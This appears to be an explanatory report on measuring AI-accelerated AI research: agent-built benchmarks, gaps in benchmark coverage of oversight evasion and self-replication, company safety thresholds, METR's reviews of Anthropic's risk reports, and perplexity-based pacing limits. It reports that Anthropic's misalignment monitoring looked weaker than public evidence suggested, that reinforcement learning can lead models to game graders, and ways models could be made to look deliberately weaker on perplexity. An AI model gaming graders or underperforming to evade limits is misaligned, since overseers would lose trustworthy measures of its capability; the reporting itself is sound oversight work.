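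The agent, based on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, had ten rounds to write ten tasks that were hard but worth solving. To rule out impossible tasks, it also had to supply a reference solution that scored at least 0.9 with the real grader. AI judges then checked each benchmark for faults. In one case, a judge found that files meant to hold neutral evidence contained notes that gave away the answers.

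In some runs a person gave the agent one sentence about what to test. In others, a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material. These are the scores that four models got on the resulting benchmarks, where a lower score means a harder benchmark. The two guided rows are for a benchmark on whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
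|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Giving the agent detailed direction made its benchmark much harder, including for Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, whose results the agent never saw. A single sentence of direction had much less effect. On a second subject, detailed direction lowered Claude's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. On a third, the researchers copied a run after five rounds and gave human advice to only one copy, and that copy produced the harder benchmark.

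The sample is small, with ten tasks per benchmark and only one run without guidance. The unguided agent also chose its own subject, which may explain part of the difference. Muse Spark built the benchmarks, attempted them, marked the answers and judged the benchmarks' quality, so its judgments were not independent.

The results still suggest that people contribute most when they explain in detail what is worth measuring. Li and colleagues expect this to change as models improve. They also argue that working with people is a safer path for research agents, but this experiment measured benchmark quality, not safety.

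### Risks missing from popular benchmarks

The choice of what to measure has left large gaps in public testing. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) by Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, which Caban cites, used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the European Union's AI Act. It found none that tested evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Of the coverage relevant to the act, 61.6% concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% unreliable performance.

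The study examined a selection of popular benchmarks, so Caban goes too far in describing the result as covering all public ones. Specialised tests exist, such as METR's RE-Bench, which consists of AI research engineering tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, which tests skills that an AI system would need to copy itself. The study shows that high scores on the popular benchmarks it covered provide almost no direct evidence about these risks, so a company has to look for that evidence elsewhere.

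### When does AI-driven research call for stronger safeguards?

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. All three of the frameworks compared here cover AI that speeds up AI research, but they define the threshold differently. The definitions for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and those for Google DeepMind from its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025:

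| Company | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI roughly doubles the pace of progress, or the company expects it to |
| OpenAI, "High" level | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | An AI researcher better than any human, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
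| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would be at Anthropic's threshold and arguably past Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration. It might also have reached OpenAI's High level, but it would be far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. The same speed-up could therefore require action at one company and not at another.

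A company can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold before relying on it. Thresholds based on pace depend on records of how quickly models improve, and those records become clear only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic includes expected acceleration, which helps reduce this delay, but forecasts are easier to dispute than records.

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used internal tests of research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey about model use, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Although this evidence goes well beyond public benchmarks, METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought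 the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

Anthropic's next report, in August, stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, which is too close to two to establish whether the true figure was above or below it.

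METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

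### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as that review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

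METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR divided the growth rate of the scores since October 2025 by the growth rate before then:

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

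Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The ratio also depends on the scale. As Lewis warned, the scale's steps may be unequal, so gaining twice as many points a year may not mean twice as much progress. The benchmarks are also running out of tasks that the leading models fail.

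METR's access let it check explanations that can't be separated using scores alone. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's help alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast, so the pace can have doubled without AI alone quite doubling it.

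The interviews also provided evidence unavailable from a benchmark. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could happen soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

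Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they must rely on METR's judgment.

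METR also depends on Anthropic for access. It took no payment but used free tokens from the company. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

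Outside reviews don't always involve such heavy redaction. In a pilot study earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. That study concerned the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. Companies may always be more reluctant to publish evidence about how they speed up their research, because it is more commercially sensitive.

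### Low risk for the wrong reason

Outside reviewers can also accept a company's conclusion but disagree with its reasons. In October 2026, METR published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that people didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

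The reason an agent's risk is low matters especially when the agent can improve itself. Safeguards that keep the risk low may still keep a more capable agent safe, but if the risk is low because the agent's ability is limited, each improvement removes some of that protection.

METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

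### Pacing development by text prediction

Each company currently decides for itself how to respond to its threshold. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

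Such an agreement needs a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

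A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity avoids some faults of agent benchmarks because it needs no grader and no task can be impossible. Evaluators can also use new text that is not in any model's training data.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An agent's success also depends on how well it plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes, and a better harness can improve the agent's work without changing the model's perplexity.

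A limit also changes the incentive to game the measure, because companies that want their models to look strong on a leaderboard would want them to look weak under a limit. A company could easily raise a model's perplexity by changing how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a text of 100 tokens. If another model divides the same text into 80 longer tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, its perplexity is 10^(100/80), or about 17.8, so it looks much weaker although it predicts the text equally well. Evaluators could prevent this by measuring prediction per character, but a company could also train a model to be worse at predicting ordinary text and no worse at its work.

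Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could therefore use it to keep improving its agents. Reinforcement learning also rewards whatever the grader accepts, so using more of it could lead models to game their graders more. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.
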